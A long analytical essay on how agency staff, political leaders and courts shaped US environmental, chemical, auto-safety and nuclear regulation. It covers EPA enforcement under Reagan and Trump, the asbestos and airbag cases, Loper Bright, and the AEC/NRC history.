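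Enforcement jumped when Reagan took office, apparently because staff wanted to finish what they could before the new leadership stopped them. It stayed high for several months after he replaced the agency's leaders, and fell only when the budget cut took effect in October 1981. After Gorsuch resigned, enforcement quickly returned to its 1980 level and kept rising. Wood concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and the zeal to use them, and that such an agency can even move in the opposite direction from the one they want.

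The budget cut may have worked for two reasons, which the study cannot fully separate. It left less money for inspections, and because Congress had approved it, staff could no longer tell themselves that legislators were on their side. Wood also found that the resistance showed up in his monthly figures but not in annual totals, in which the EPA appeared to have obeyed Reagan promptly.

The table above shows a little of the same resistance, since clean air orders rose in fiscal 1981 before falling sharply. But referrals to the Justice Department fell by 44 percent that year. The difference probably arose because regional staff could issue many orders themselves, while a lawsuit needed the support of headquarters and another department. Zealous staff could therefore delay the decline in routine work but not in the largest cases. The study covers one episode at one agency and counts actions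 without weighing their seriousness, so it does not establish that technical staff generally protect a law.

### Sixteen lawsuits in a year

The Justice Department filed 16 civil complaints for the EPA in the first year of Trump's second term, according to *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026) by the Environmental Integrity Project, an environmental watchdog group. By the group's count, that is 76 percent fewer than in Biden's first year (67), 81 percent fewer than in the first year of Trump's first term (86) and 87 percent fewer than in the first year of Obama's second term (127).

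The researchers downloaded civil judicial cases from the EPA's public enforcement database and removed bankruptcies and disputes over access to sites. For the three earlier administrations they relied on the database, which EPA staff said was more reliable for older years. Recent cases take time to appear there, so for 2025 they also searched the federal courts' electronic files and corrected any wrong dates. This search could only add complaints that the database had missed. Even if the researchers had overlooked ten more, the total would have been 26, less than half of Biden's.

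The Environmental Integrity Project acknowledges a weakness in first-year counts. A case can take a year or more to prepare, so a new administration inherits much of its work. Settlements are therefore a poor test of the current leadership. Courts approved 40 in the current administration's first year, compared with 112 in Biden's, and previous administrations had begun 33 of the 40. Complaints are a better test because the Justice Department still has to decide whether to file them, although they also depend on earlier investigations.

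The president's party does not predict the number of complaints filed. Trump's first administration filed more in its opening year than Biden's did. In 2017 the new leadership inherited a largely intact caseload and enforcement staff.

Staff losses were much greater in 2025. At least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division left within about a year, according to an E&E News analysis cited in NPR's *Trump's EPA issues record low legal actions against polluters, watchdog group finds* (2026). The EPA's leaders also made enforcement harder to start. In a March 2025 memo, they required a political appointee's advance approval for any action that would "unduly burden" energy production or shut down an energy facility, but did not define "unduly burden". In a December memo, they told staff to prefer help and informal contact to formal cases, and required approval for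 most of the monitoring and independent audits that the agency might demand from a violator.

The small number of new lawsuits could thus be due to a lack of lawyers, the approval rules, or staff deciding that a case was not worth the trouble. The Environmental Integrity Project attributes the decline to deliberate policy. The memos support this explanation for energy companies, but they do not show how many cases each cause stopped.

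Counts by other groups also show a decline. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, another watchdog, found 15 settled cases, compared with 71 in Biden's first year, according to Common Dreams' *Corporate Polluters Running Rampant Under Trump*. Only one of the 15 concerned a violation of the Clean Air Act, compared with 26 in the first year of Trump's first administration. The total is lower than the 40 above, probably because the group dated settlements by when the government submitted them to a court, which leaves out deals that Biden's officials had already reached.

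Later evidence is patchier. Capital & Main's *EPA Oil and Gas Enforcement Drops in New Mexico Under Trump* (2026) counts the inspection reports, information requests and enforcement documents that the EPA posted for New Mexico oil and gas companies. There were 26 in 2021, 24 in 2022, 10 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 up to 4 November. An EPA official replied that enforcement "has not declined" and that the state takes the lead on air quality. The state's environment department said that joint enforcement had become rarer. The EPA had flown inspections over the oilfields for the state in 2019 and 2020, during Trump's first term. These are small numbers from one state, and the drop from the 2021 peak may not be entirely due to Trump. Drugmand's *DOJ's Environmental Enforcement Arm Has Been Captured by Industry, Critics Say* (July 2026) reported that the Justice Department was suing states over their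 efforts to hold oil companies accountable.

### Why the EPA could also report a record

In March 2026 the EPA announced its "strongest enforcement and compliance results in years" (EPA 2026). It had concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years, and over 2,300 in Trump's first year back in office. Zeldin said the days of "overzealous prosecution and partisan agendas" were over. Jeffrey Hall, the head of enforcement, argued that dealing swiftly with clear violations produces better compliance.

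This claim and the watchdogs' count can both be accurate, because they concern different things. Of the 2,127 conclusions, only 49 were judicial, the lowest number in the ten years covered by EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026). The other 2,078 were administrative orders, which an agency can issue without the Justice Department. Biden was also president for the first 111 days of the fiscal year.

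Much of the rise came from one kind of paperwork violation. The EPA reports that it concluded more than 300 cases about inventories of lead water pipes, which utilities had to submit for the first time by October 2024. Without those cases, the total would have been at most about 1,827, slightly below the 1,851 of the year before. The inventories matter to public health because a city cannot replace lead pipes until it knows where they are. But it is much easier to pursue a utility for filing late than a refinery that disputes its emissions, and the total counts both cases equally.

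The Environmental Integrity Project found that the EPA settled 1,648 administrative cases from Trump's inauguration to the end of September 2025, 35 percent more than in the same months under Biden in 2021. But two provisions, on drinking water and on plans for chemical accidents, accounted for nearly 40 percent of those cases. Half of the settled cases carried a penalty, compared with 59 percent under Biden and 66 percent in Trump's first term.

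Sellers, Nost and colleagues (2026), in *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, checked the agency's announcement line by line for EDGI. Of the air pollution cases concluded in Trump's first year for which they had full records, 87 percent relied on inspections made before he took office. The agency did more than close inherited cases, since it began 1,823 administrative cases that year, compared with 1,246 in Biden's last. But 71 percent of the cases it both began and concluded within the year carried no penalty, up from 18 percent in Biden's last year. The pipe inventories probably explain part of that increase. Sellers and colleagues also wrongly complain that the annual report omits judicial cases. The figure of 49 appears in its tables.

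The decline in court cases began before Trump's second term. Judicial conclusions fell from 115 in fiscal 2021 to 60 in fiscal 2024 under the Biden administration, which supported these laws. Stoll and Fredrickson, both members of EDGI, accept in *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* that Biden never fully restored enforcement. The agency that Zeldin took over was therefore already bringing fewer big cases than it had in Trump's first term.

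### Cases, penalties, inspections and pollution

A former EPA air enforcement official told the House Energy and Commerce Committee during Trump's first term that each measure of enforcement shows a different part of the whole. Someone could easily choose the measure that suits them from the agency's figures for the two latest fiscal years.

| Measure | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | What can mislead |
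|---|---|---|---|
| All civil cases concluded | 1,851 | 2,127 | Late paperwork counts as much as a major leak |
| Judicial cases concluded | 60 | 49 | Most began years earlier |
| On-site inspections | 8,611 | 8,296 | A short visit counts as much as a full one |
| Off-site checks | 4,012 | 5,724 | Inspectors may see only what a company sends them |
| Civil penalties | $1.77 billion | $652 million | One company can supply most of the total |
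| Criminal defendants charged | 121 | 156 | Investigations take years |
| Pollution that violators must cut | 323 million pounds | 116 million pounds | An estimate of future cuts, dominated by a few cases |

Penalty totals vary especially widely from year to year. The truck maker Hino accounted for $449 million, or 69 percent, of the 2025 total, and Inside Climate News points out that the government announced that settlement five days before Trump's inauguration. Without it, the total would be about $203 million, which is unremarkable but still more than the full total in four of the previous eight years. The fall from 2024 is weak evidence against Zeldin, because a single very large penalty inflated that year's total too.

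Inspections matter because they supply the cases of later years. They fell only slightly overall, but much more under some laws. According to Sellers and colleagues, inspections under the toxic substances law fell from 1,284 in 2024 to 834 in 2025, and those for lead paint from 659 to 405. Inspections under the Clean Water Act fell only from 3,194 to 3,111 and remained well above their level in Biden's first year. EDGI tracked 24 enforcement measures over the first ten months of 2025 and found that seven, including complaints filed, were at their worst level in twenty years. The other 17 were not, so "collapse" describes the court cases much better than the whole programme.

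None of these numbers measures pollution itself. Emissions depend on the economy, the weather, plant closures and state inspectors as well as on the EPA, and a company that stops maintaining its filters may not pollute noticeably more for some time. In January 2026 the EPA's database listed 697 facilities with high-priority air violations more than 34 months old, and only 12 percent of those facilities had faced any formal action in the previous year. Critics sometimes cite this backlog, which mainly shows that the EPA and the states had enforced weakly before 2025 as well, because violations that old began under Biden.

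Supporters of lighter enforcement have a serious argument that more fines and prosecutions do not necessarily protect the environment and may punish firms that are trying to comply. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published this argument against the Clinton administration in 1998. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* lends it some support. The study used close elections to compare firms that had donated to winning politicians with otherwise similar firms. The connected firms faced less enforcement and lower penalties under the Clean Air Act, but the study found no difference in regulated emissions between the two groups.

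That result concerns favours to particular firms while the general threat of punishment remained. Firms might behave differently if the EPA became lenient with everyone. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by paper mills and estimated that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took notice. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. If this holds more widely, the growing share of cases with no penalty is likely to weaken deterrence more than the rising number of cases strengthens it. Confirming this would take some years of emissions data, and a new administration may be in office by then.

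The leadership's motives, like its figures, are mixed. Officials seem to support some pollution laws but resist applying others to favoured industries. The EPA charged more criminal defendants in fiscal 2025 than in any year since 2016 and pursued illegal pesticide imports energetically, and these actions do not suggest hostility to pollution law as a whole. But the special approval rule applied to energy producers, the industry that the president had promised to help, and a staff shortage would not explain singling them out.

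### Why the first decline ended and the second has not

Reagan could have vetoed a stricter law, so Congress made it politically damaging for him to keep Gorsuch. Democrats controlled the House and could issue subpoenas, many Republicans still supported pollution control, and EPA employees leaked documents to reporters. The withheld files then turned a dispute about budgets into a scandal about possible corruption. Reagan faced re-election in 1984 and could end the trouble by replacing one person. The agency recovered quickly because most of its staff were still there. In fiscal 1983 it employed about five-sixths as many people as in 1980, and according to Wood's evidence they were keen to return to work.

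Those pressures were much weaker in 2025 and 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and Marc Boom, a former EPA adviser, said in Between The Lines' *Post Election, Can Democrats Restore EPA Regulations Decimated by Trump-GOP?* that Congress had not given the agency sustained scrutiny. The EPA had not usefully answered requests from senior Democrats, who could not compel answers while in the minority. Congress had also withdrawn money for pollution monitoring and postponed a charge on methane. Boom did not expect the administration to change its approach if control of Congress changed after the November 2026 elections, but he thought hearings could establish who had made which decisions.

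The administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 54.4 percent, according to EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), but Congress cut it by only about 4 percent. That may not have protected enforcement, even though the budget was what finally subdued the staff in Wood's study. The EPA had already announced a 23 percent reduction in its workforce, more than the 17 percent it lost over the three years to 1983. It relied heavily on resignation offers, which did not require a smaller appropriation, and an agency head is not obliged to fill vacancies just because there is money for the salaries.

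State agencies could take over some of the work, as Gorsuch and Zeldin both proposed, but 27 states have cut their environmental agencies' budgets over the past 15 years, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *State of Decline* (2025). Mississippi cut its agency's budget by 71 percent. Private groups can still bring citizen suits under most of the main pollution laws, though they cannot inspect a plant without its owner's consent.

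A new administrator could easily withdraw the two memos, but Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Attack on the EPA Is More Consequential This Time* (2026) presents the changes as harder to reverse than those of Trump's first term. Cliff Villa, who spent more than twenty years as an EPA lawyer under both parties, told Capital & Main that the agency had lost institutional knowledge that is "not easy to replace". Ruckelshaus mainly had to let experienced people do their jobs, whereas Zeldin's successor may first have to hire and train them. The Justice Department would also need new environmental lawyers before it could take many of the EPA's cases to court.

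## Asbestos and car restraints: what courts did to two safety laws

Under Gorsuch and Zeldin, the EPA's own leaders slowed its work. Judges can also decide how much a safety law achieves, and they have blocked some safety rules and preserved others. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out a ban on asbestos that the EPA had spent ten years preparing. In 1983 the Supreme Court stopped the Reagan administration from dropping a rule that would have put airbags or automatic seat belts in every new car. In both cases the judges ruled that the agency had not justified its decision.

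### The asbestos ban and the "least burdensome" test

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made companies submit new chemicals to the EPA for review, but it let the tens of thousands already on sale remain on the market untested. Section 6 let the agency restrict an existing chemical if it found an "unreasonable risk", a term Congress did not define. The EPA chose asbestos as its test case. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild 2023), a history that draws on the agency's archives, cites an estimate that asbestos still kills more than 40,000 Americans a year.

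The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule, and issued one in July 1989. In between, it had to contend with the president's budget office, which wanted the workplace safety agency to deal with asbestos instead. The rule banned almost all asbestos products in stages. The EPA expected it to save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 if deaths prevented later counted for less. It expected the rule to cost $450 million to $800 million, or between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life saved.

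Manufacturers sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A unanimous panel set the ban aside in an opinion by Judge Smith, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. The Environmental Protection Agency* (1991). According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the court clarified a month later that the ban remained in force only for products that nobody was making, importing or processing when the EPA issued the rule.

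The main dispute was over Section 6's requirement that the EPA choose the "least burdensome" control that would protect people adequately. The section listed possible controls, from a complete ban through limits on quantity to a warning label. The EPA had calculated the costs and benefits of various bans but not of anything milder. The court held that it should have started with the mildest control and moved to a harsher one only if the remaining risk was unacceptable. The agency had to estimate, for each control, how many lives it would save and at what cost.

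Suppose a product will kill 100 people if nobody regulates it, and up to 20 deaths would be an acceptable risk. These figures are invented.

| Control | Lives saved | Deaths remaining | Total cost | Cost of each extra life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 30 | 70 | $6 million | $0.2 million |
| Workplace limits | 60 | 40 | $36 million | $1 million |
| Ban on most uses | 85 | 15 | $111 million | $3 million |
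| Complete ban | 97 | 3 | $351 million | $20 million |

An agency that compares the complete ban only with doing nothing will find that the ban saves 97 lives at about $3.6 million each, which looks reasonable. The full comparison shows that the last 12 lives cost $20 million each. Under the court's test, the agency must stop at the ban on most uses, because that is the first control to bring deaths below 20.

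The EPA's actual rule had the same weakness. The judges pointed out that banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost about a quarter of a billion dollars and prevent fewer than half as many deaths as swallowed toothpicks would cause over the same thirteen years. The EPA replied that its figures left out many benefits, including the effect of low-level exposure on the general public. The court said unquantified benefits could tip a close case but could not justify unlimited costs.

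The test also required a lot of work. EPA officials told congressional auditors in 1994 that they would need a separate analysis for each use of a chemical, and that there could be a hundred or more uses. A hundred uses with four possible controls each would require 400 comparisons. In one passage the court went further, writing that a ban could not stand if "any other regulation" would achieve an acceptable risk. A 1992 case note, which Rothschild quotes, warned that opponents could then always propose a slightly narrower rule.

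### Why the EPA gave up the power

The EPA asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. Charles Elkins, who had run the office that wrote the ban, later said he could not persuade Linda Fisher, the political appointee in charge, to ask for an appeal. He suspected that she thought the rule was excessive.

The agency could also have tried again. Its general counsel, E. Donald Elliott, believed the judges really wanted some evidence that it had considered milder measures, and urged the staff to rewrite the rule. But Mark Greenwood, who ran the toxics programme, doubted he could have found anyone willing to work on it. Rothschild attributes the decision not to try again to low morale, a lack of support from the agency's leaders and industry's existing move away from asbestos. American consumption had fallen to less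 than a third of its 1973 peak by Reagan's first term. The EPA negotiated voluntary agreements instead, and did not try to ban another existing chemical under section 6 before Congress amended the act in 2016.

On this account, the court struck down one rule, but it was the agency that left its power unused for a quarter of a century. The air pollution staff in Wood's study had worked harder when hostile leaders arrived, but the toxics staff gave up after losing in court. The evidence is limited because much of it comes from interviews recorded about twenty years later, and Elkins was defending his own work. Elliott also called the burden set by the opinion "impossible and impractical", so the wording of the judgment probably did discourage the staff, even if a second attempt might have succeeded.

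### A new statute and a second ban

Reformers blamed the statute. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to decide, without considering cost, whether a risk was unreasonable. If the agency finds that it is, it must regulate, though it still weighs costs when choosing how. To win Republican votes, Democrats accepted wider preemption, which meant federal law would override more state law. States then had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards.

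Rothschild thinks this was a bad bargain, because an agency that does not want to regulate can now avoid it earlier, when it measures the risk. The first Trump administration did so with the carcinogen 1,4-dioxane. It left out exposure through air and water because other laws could cover them, although there was no federal limit on the chemical in tap water. It then found no unreasonable risk to the general public.

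In March 2024 the Biden administration used the amended act to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos still known to be imported into the United States. Chemical industry groups sued because they thought the rule was too strict, while a steelworkers' union and several health groups sued because they thought it was too weak. After the change of president, the EPA asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the case while it considered a rewrite that might take two and a half years. The agency dropped that plan in July 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reported.

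The Trump administration then defended Biden's ban. Its lawyer told the judges in June 2026 that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the groups that wanted a stricter rule. Industry opposition had also weakened. Olin, one of the few American companies that had still used chrysotile, left the lawsuit that spring to seek a two-year extension from the EPA, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*.

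On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban because no challenger had proved standing. The judges had raised the question themselves a few days before the hearing. Judge Engelhardt explained in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that the industry groups had barely mentioned standing in their opening brief and had not identified any injured member. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls this the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. But the court did not decide whether the ban was lawful, and the ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

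A different panel of the same court had already made the next ban harder to impose. In September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, it struck down a 2024 rule against most uses of methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent that has killed people who inhaled it. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, the main holdings are that the EPA must judge each use of a chemical separately instead of the chemical as a whole, and that it may not assume workers go without protective equipment. The EPA had also set a short-term exposure limit of 16 parts per million, while the workplace safety agency allows 125. The judges faulted the EPA for basing its limit on a study of twelve people without adequately explaining why it had passed over other research.

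Later Fifth Circuit panels must follow that decision. A challenge to a third rule, on the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene, is pending in the same court, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026).

### A car safety rule that the government tried to drop

Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) soon began to administer. Few Americans wore seat belts, so the agency wanted to require passive restraints, which protect people without any effort from them. Car makers could install either airbags or belts that closed automatically. The government adopted, postponed and suspended versions of this rule for years. In 1977 it settled on a version that would start with 1982 models, and estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths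 a year.

The Reagan administration rescinded the rule in October 1981, when American car makers were in financial trouble. NHTSA said it had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Owners could detach most of these belts and leave them undone, so the agency said the rule might cost $1 billion and save few lives.

Insurance companies, which pay for crash injuries, challenged the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency must justify repealing a safety rule in the same way as issuing one. A decision is unlawful if the agency ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed this test, because it had never considered requiring airbags, the obvious alternative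 if detachable belts would not work.

Five justices also found that NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt works until someone detaches it, so people who seldom bother with belts might well leave it connected. The other four thought NHTSA's explanation was adequate. Justice Rehnquist wrote for them that a newly elected administration may reasonably reassess the costs and benefits of its programmes, as long as it stays within the statute.

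The Court could demand better reasons but could not order airbags. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule that phased in passive restraints from 1986 to cover all new cars by September 1989. The rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws first, which did not happen. Many manufacturers still chose automatic belts, as NHTSA had predicted. Congress required airbags in a 1991 statute, which applied to all new cars from September 1997, fourteen years after the Court's decision.

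The insurers could sue because NHTSA had formally repealed the rule. If NHTSA had kept the rule but ignored violations, the insurers would have faced the presumption that courts do not review an agency's decision not to enforce.

### From writing rules to ordering recalls

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that judges had already changed how NHTSA worked. Congress had created the programme to force manufacturers to adopt safer designs, but after the mid-1970s the agency issued few important new rules and relied increasingly on recalls, which require manufacturers to repair defective cars.

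Mashaw and Harfst trace much of this change to the different evidence courts required for rules and for recalls. A rule about future cars rests on predictions, which manufacturers can challenge. In 1972 an appeals court delayed the passive restraint rule because NHTSA had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough. In 1978 another court struck down important parts of a rule on truck brakes because the agency had not shown that the new systems were reliable on the road. Recalls were easier to defend. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, the D.C. Circuit let the government prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying their engineering cause.

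The agency kept losing one kind of case and winning the other, so it had good reason to shift its staff. But recalls probably improved safety less, because a recall at best restores a car to its intended design, many owners never bring their cars in, and mechanical defects cause only a small share of crashes.

Courts were only part of the cause, as Mashaw and Harfst recognise. In 1974 Congress banned rules requiring a device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up, because drivers hated it. The same law strengthened recalls. Courts also sometimes ruled for NHTSA, as when the D.C. Circuit upheld the 1977 passive restraint rule. Evidence from other agencies is more reassuring. William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) examined rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995 and found that the agencies usually achieved their aims in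 the end.

Strict review, however, is a heavier burden on agencies that want to regulate, because an agency must defend the evidence for each rule it writes. *State Farm* makes an unwilling agency explain itself when it repeals a rule, but most unwilling agencies can avoid that effort by not starting new rules.

### Hostile judges or strict ones

A judge who sets aside a safety rule may be hostile to its purpose or may simply be holding the agency to the statute and the evidence. Judges publish reasons in either case, so the fact that a judge gave reasons does not show which it was.

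The statute's text supports the court's strict review of the asbestos bans. Congress had required the "least burdensome" regulation, and the EPA had not compared its bans with anything less burdensome, although its own guidelines recommended doing so. The judges also accepted some of the EPA's choices, such as its discount rate. But they gave weight to industry claims that asbestos substitutes might cause cancer, even though the agency had examined and rejected those claims. They also took seriously a warning that asbestos-free brakes would cause accidents, although European cars already used them. Rothschild concludes that the court combined fair criticism with careless pronouncements on science. That seems right. The statute alone was enough to explain the result, but hostility, or perhaps overconfidence, better explains the parts of the opinion that went beyond the statute.

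A more useful test is whether judges apply the same standard when it helps regulation. The Fifth Circuit did in November 2026, when its strict approach to standing left the asbestos ban in place. *East Fork* is harder to classify. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, praised the decision for requiring scientific evidence and attention to real workplaces, while the campaign group Toxic-Free Future said it left people exposed to a solvent that can kill, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned*. The judges asked the EPA to explain why it preferred a study of twelve people, which is ordinary review. But they also objected to the agency's use of an early sign of harm instead of harm itself, and Congress meant the agency's toxicologists to make that kind of judgment.

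People have the same argument about the Supreme Court. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, counts six significant losses for environmentalists in four years, under four different statutes. They include *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which rejected the Obama power-plant policy, *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), which removed many wetlands from the Clean Water Act's protection, and *Loper Bright*. Lazarus argues that courts adapted other areas of law for decades to make environmental protection work, and now use those areas to weaken it.

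His sixth case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), lends the charge some support. Environmental groups had challenged a federal agency's approval of an oil railway in Utah, and the Court told judges to defer to the agency's view of which effects to study. A year earlier, in *Loper Bright*, it had told judges not to defer to agencies, and environmentalists lost both times. The Court explained that *Loper Bright* concerns what a statute means, while *Seven County* concerned a factual judgment that the statute leaves to the agency. That distinction is sound in principle, and no justice dissented in *Seven County*. All nine also agreed that the EPA had gone too far in *Sackett*, though four rejected the majority's test. Hostility therefore doesn't explain the outcomes of those two cases well, but it may help explain how far the majorities went.

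Jonathan Adler, a law professor who has supported a carbon tax, defended the result in *West Virginia* soon after the decision. He argues that an agency has only the powers Congress gave it, and that courts should not find a large new power in an old statute merely because the problem is urgent. He would have preferred the Court to start with the text, but the majority relied partly on Congress's failure to pass similar climate bills. Dotson (2025), in *Looking for Your Friends at a Cocktail Party*, shows that a bill's failure reveals little about what Congress thinks, since only 365 of the nearly 18,000 bills and resolutions introduced in 2021 and 2022 became law. Congress had also funded the EPA's work on the power-plant policy for three years in a row. This criticism weakens the Court's reasoning more than it weakens Adler's principle.

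### What the end of deference changed

Before *Loper Bright*, courts followed *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have chosen another. The case arose after Anne Gorsuch's EPA reinterpreted the Clean Air Act to let a factory add polluting equipment without a strict permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists sued and lost. *Chevron* deference thus first protected an administration that wanted to regulate less. Gorsuch's son Neil voted to end that deference as a Supreme Court justice in 2024.

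In *Loper Bright*, a case about herring boats that had to pay for government observers, the Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consider the agency's view, especially where it depends on facts within the agency's expertise, as Chemical Processing's *What Ditching The Chevron Deference Means for the Chemical Industry* notes. Congress can also leave a choice to the agency, for instance by using a flexible word like "reasonable", and judges then check only that the agency has stayed within its limits.

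In *East Fork*, the Fifth Circuit used *Loper Bright* against a zealous reading by the EPA. The agency argued that its experts should decide what counts as an "unreasonable risk," and the court replied that the statute sets the standard and judges interpret it. The court's answer is open to challenge, because "unreasonable" looks very much like one of the flexible words that leave a choice to the agency.

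The same rule can restrain an agency that wants to regulate less. Under *Chevron*, each administration could replace its predecessor's reading of an unclear statute with another reasonable one. The EPA did this with chemicals, assessing each use separately under Trump's 2017 procedure and whole chemicals under Biden. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes Zeldin's proposal to narrow the assessments again. Courts now settle these questions, and their answers bind later administrations unless Congress or a higher court changes them. The Fifth Circuit's answer suited Zeldin. If the judges had decided that the act required whole-chemical assessments, he could not have abandoned them just by offering another reasonable reading.

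The D.C. Circuit has already upheld one broad use of agency power without deferring to the agency. In August 2026 it approved the EPA's decision to list two "forever chemicals", which are long-lasting industrial compounds, as hazardous under the Superfund law. Judge Millett (2026) wrote the opinion, and two Trump appointees, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, sat with her.

The requirement in *State Farm* that agencies give reasons for repealing a rule still matters too. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused the Trump administration's request to cancel Biden's tighter limits on soot, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. Granting the request would have let the EPA get rid of the rule without justifying a repeal. If the EPA wants weaker limits, it must now go through rulemaking, and opponents can then challenge its evidence.

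## Nuclear safety: a technical regulator and laws it did not want

The argument over *Loper Bright* is partly about whether expert agencies deserve more trust than judges. Nuclear power is a long-running test of that question, because engineers and physicists have staffed its American regulator since the 1950s. Congress has since told the regulator to protect the wider environment, rule on a nuclear waste site and license new reactors faster. Each time the regulator was slow or unwilling, though for different reasons.

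### The Atomic Energy Commission and environmental review

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made one body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC accepted responsibility for radiation but maintained that it had no authority over other effects, such as the warm water that plants discharge into rivers and bays. A federal appeals court agreed in 1969.

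Congress then passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970. The act requires every federal agency to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of a major decision and to study alternatives. The AEC took eleven months to adopt full rules for this. Its staff would write the statements, but four provisions kept the statements from changing much:

- The boards that held licensing hearings would ignore environmental issues unless someone at the hearing raised them.
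- Nobody could raise non-radiological issues at a hearing announced before 4 March 1971, fourteen months after the act took effect.
- If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, for instance on water quality, the AEC would look no further.
- If a plant already had a construction permit, the AEC would not consider changing its design until the owner applied to operate it.

Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged the rules. The AEC replied that the act was vague enough to give it discretion, that it needed an orderly transition, and that the country faced a power crisis. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit rejected all three arguments. The court said the commission's "crabbed interpretation" of the act "makes a mockery" of it. The judges said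 an urgent need for power might justify a time limit in a particular case, but not a blanket ban on considering environmental issues.

The court ordered the AEC to rewrite all four provisions. Hearing boards would have to examine the staff's environmental statement even if nobody objected to it. The AEC itself would have to weigh a plant's benefits against its environmental harm, and consider halting construction while the design could still be changed cheaply. But the court did not tell the AEC to refuse any licence, and it said judges could probably overturn the final balance only if it was arbitrary. The Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), the ruling also warned every other federal agency that the act demanded real changes.

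The AEC wanted plants built, and environmental review threatened to delay them. That seems to explain its rules better than a lack of expertise does. Its hearing boards already dealt with complicated questions of health and radiation, and the judges doubted that adding environmental ones would have disrupted their work. The AEC does not seem to have been hostile to the environment as such, and its behaviour after it lost in court supports that reading. A new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal, and the AEC issued new rules within two months, although they slowed every pending application. That autumn he told industry executives not to expect the commission to fight their battles for them.

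### One agency becomes two

The AEC's two missions also conflicted over safety. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its experts doubted its standards for the emergency systems that cool an overheating reactor, and critics accused the commission of hiding those doubts. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, partly because of this conflict and partly because, after the 1973 oil embargo, it wanted a single agency for energy research. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

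Most of the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and kept some of their old habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but let it run until the following February. Workers soon discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid as far as a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay. Splitting the AEC removed the duty to promote nuclear power, but did not by itself make the staff willing to impose costs on the industry.

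### Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which President Reagan signed in 1983, gave the NRC three years to approve or reject an application for a permanent waste repository, or four if it explained the delay. The Department of Energy applied in June 2008 to build the repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada and its senior senator, the majority leader Harry Reid, strongly opposed the project, and President Obama had promised to stop it. In 2010 the department tried to withdraw the application. ACOEL, a society of environmental lawyers, says it did so on Obama's direct order. The NRC's licensing board refused to allow the withdrawal.

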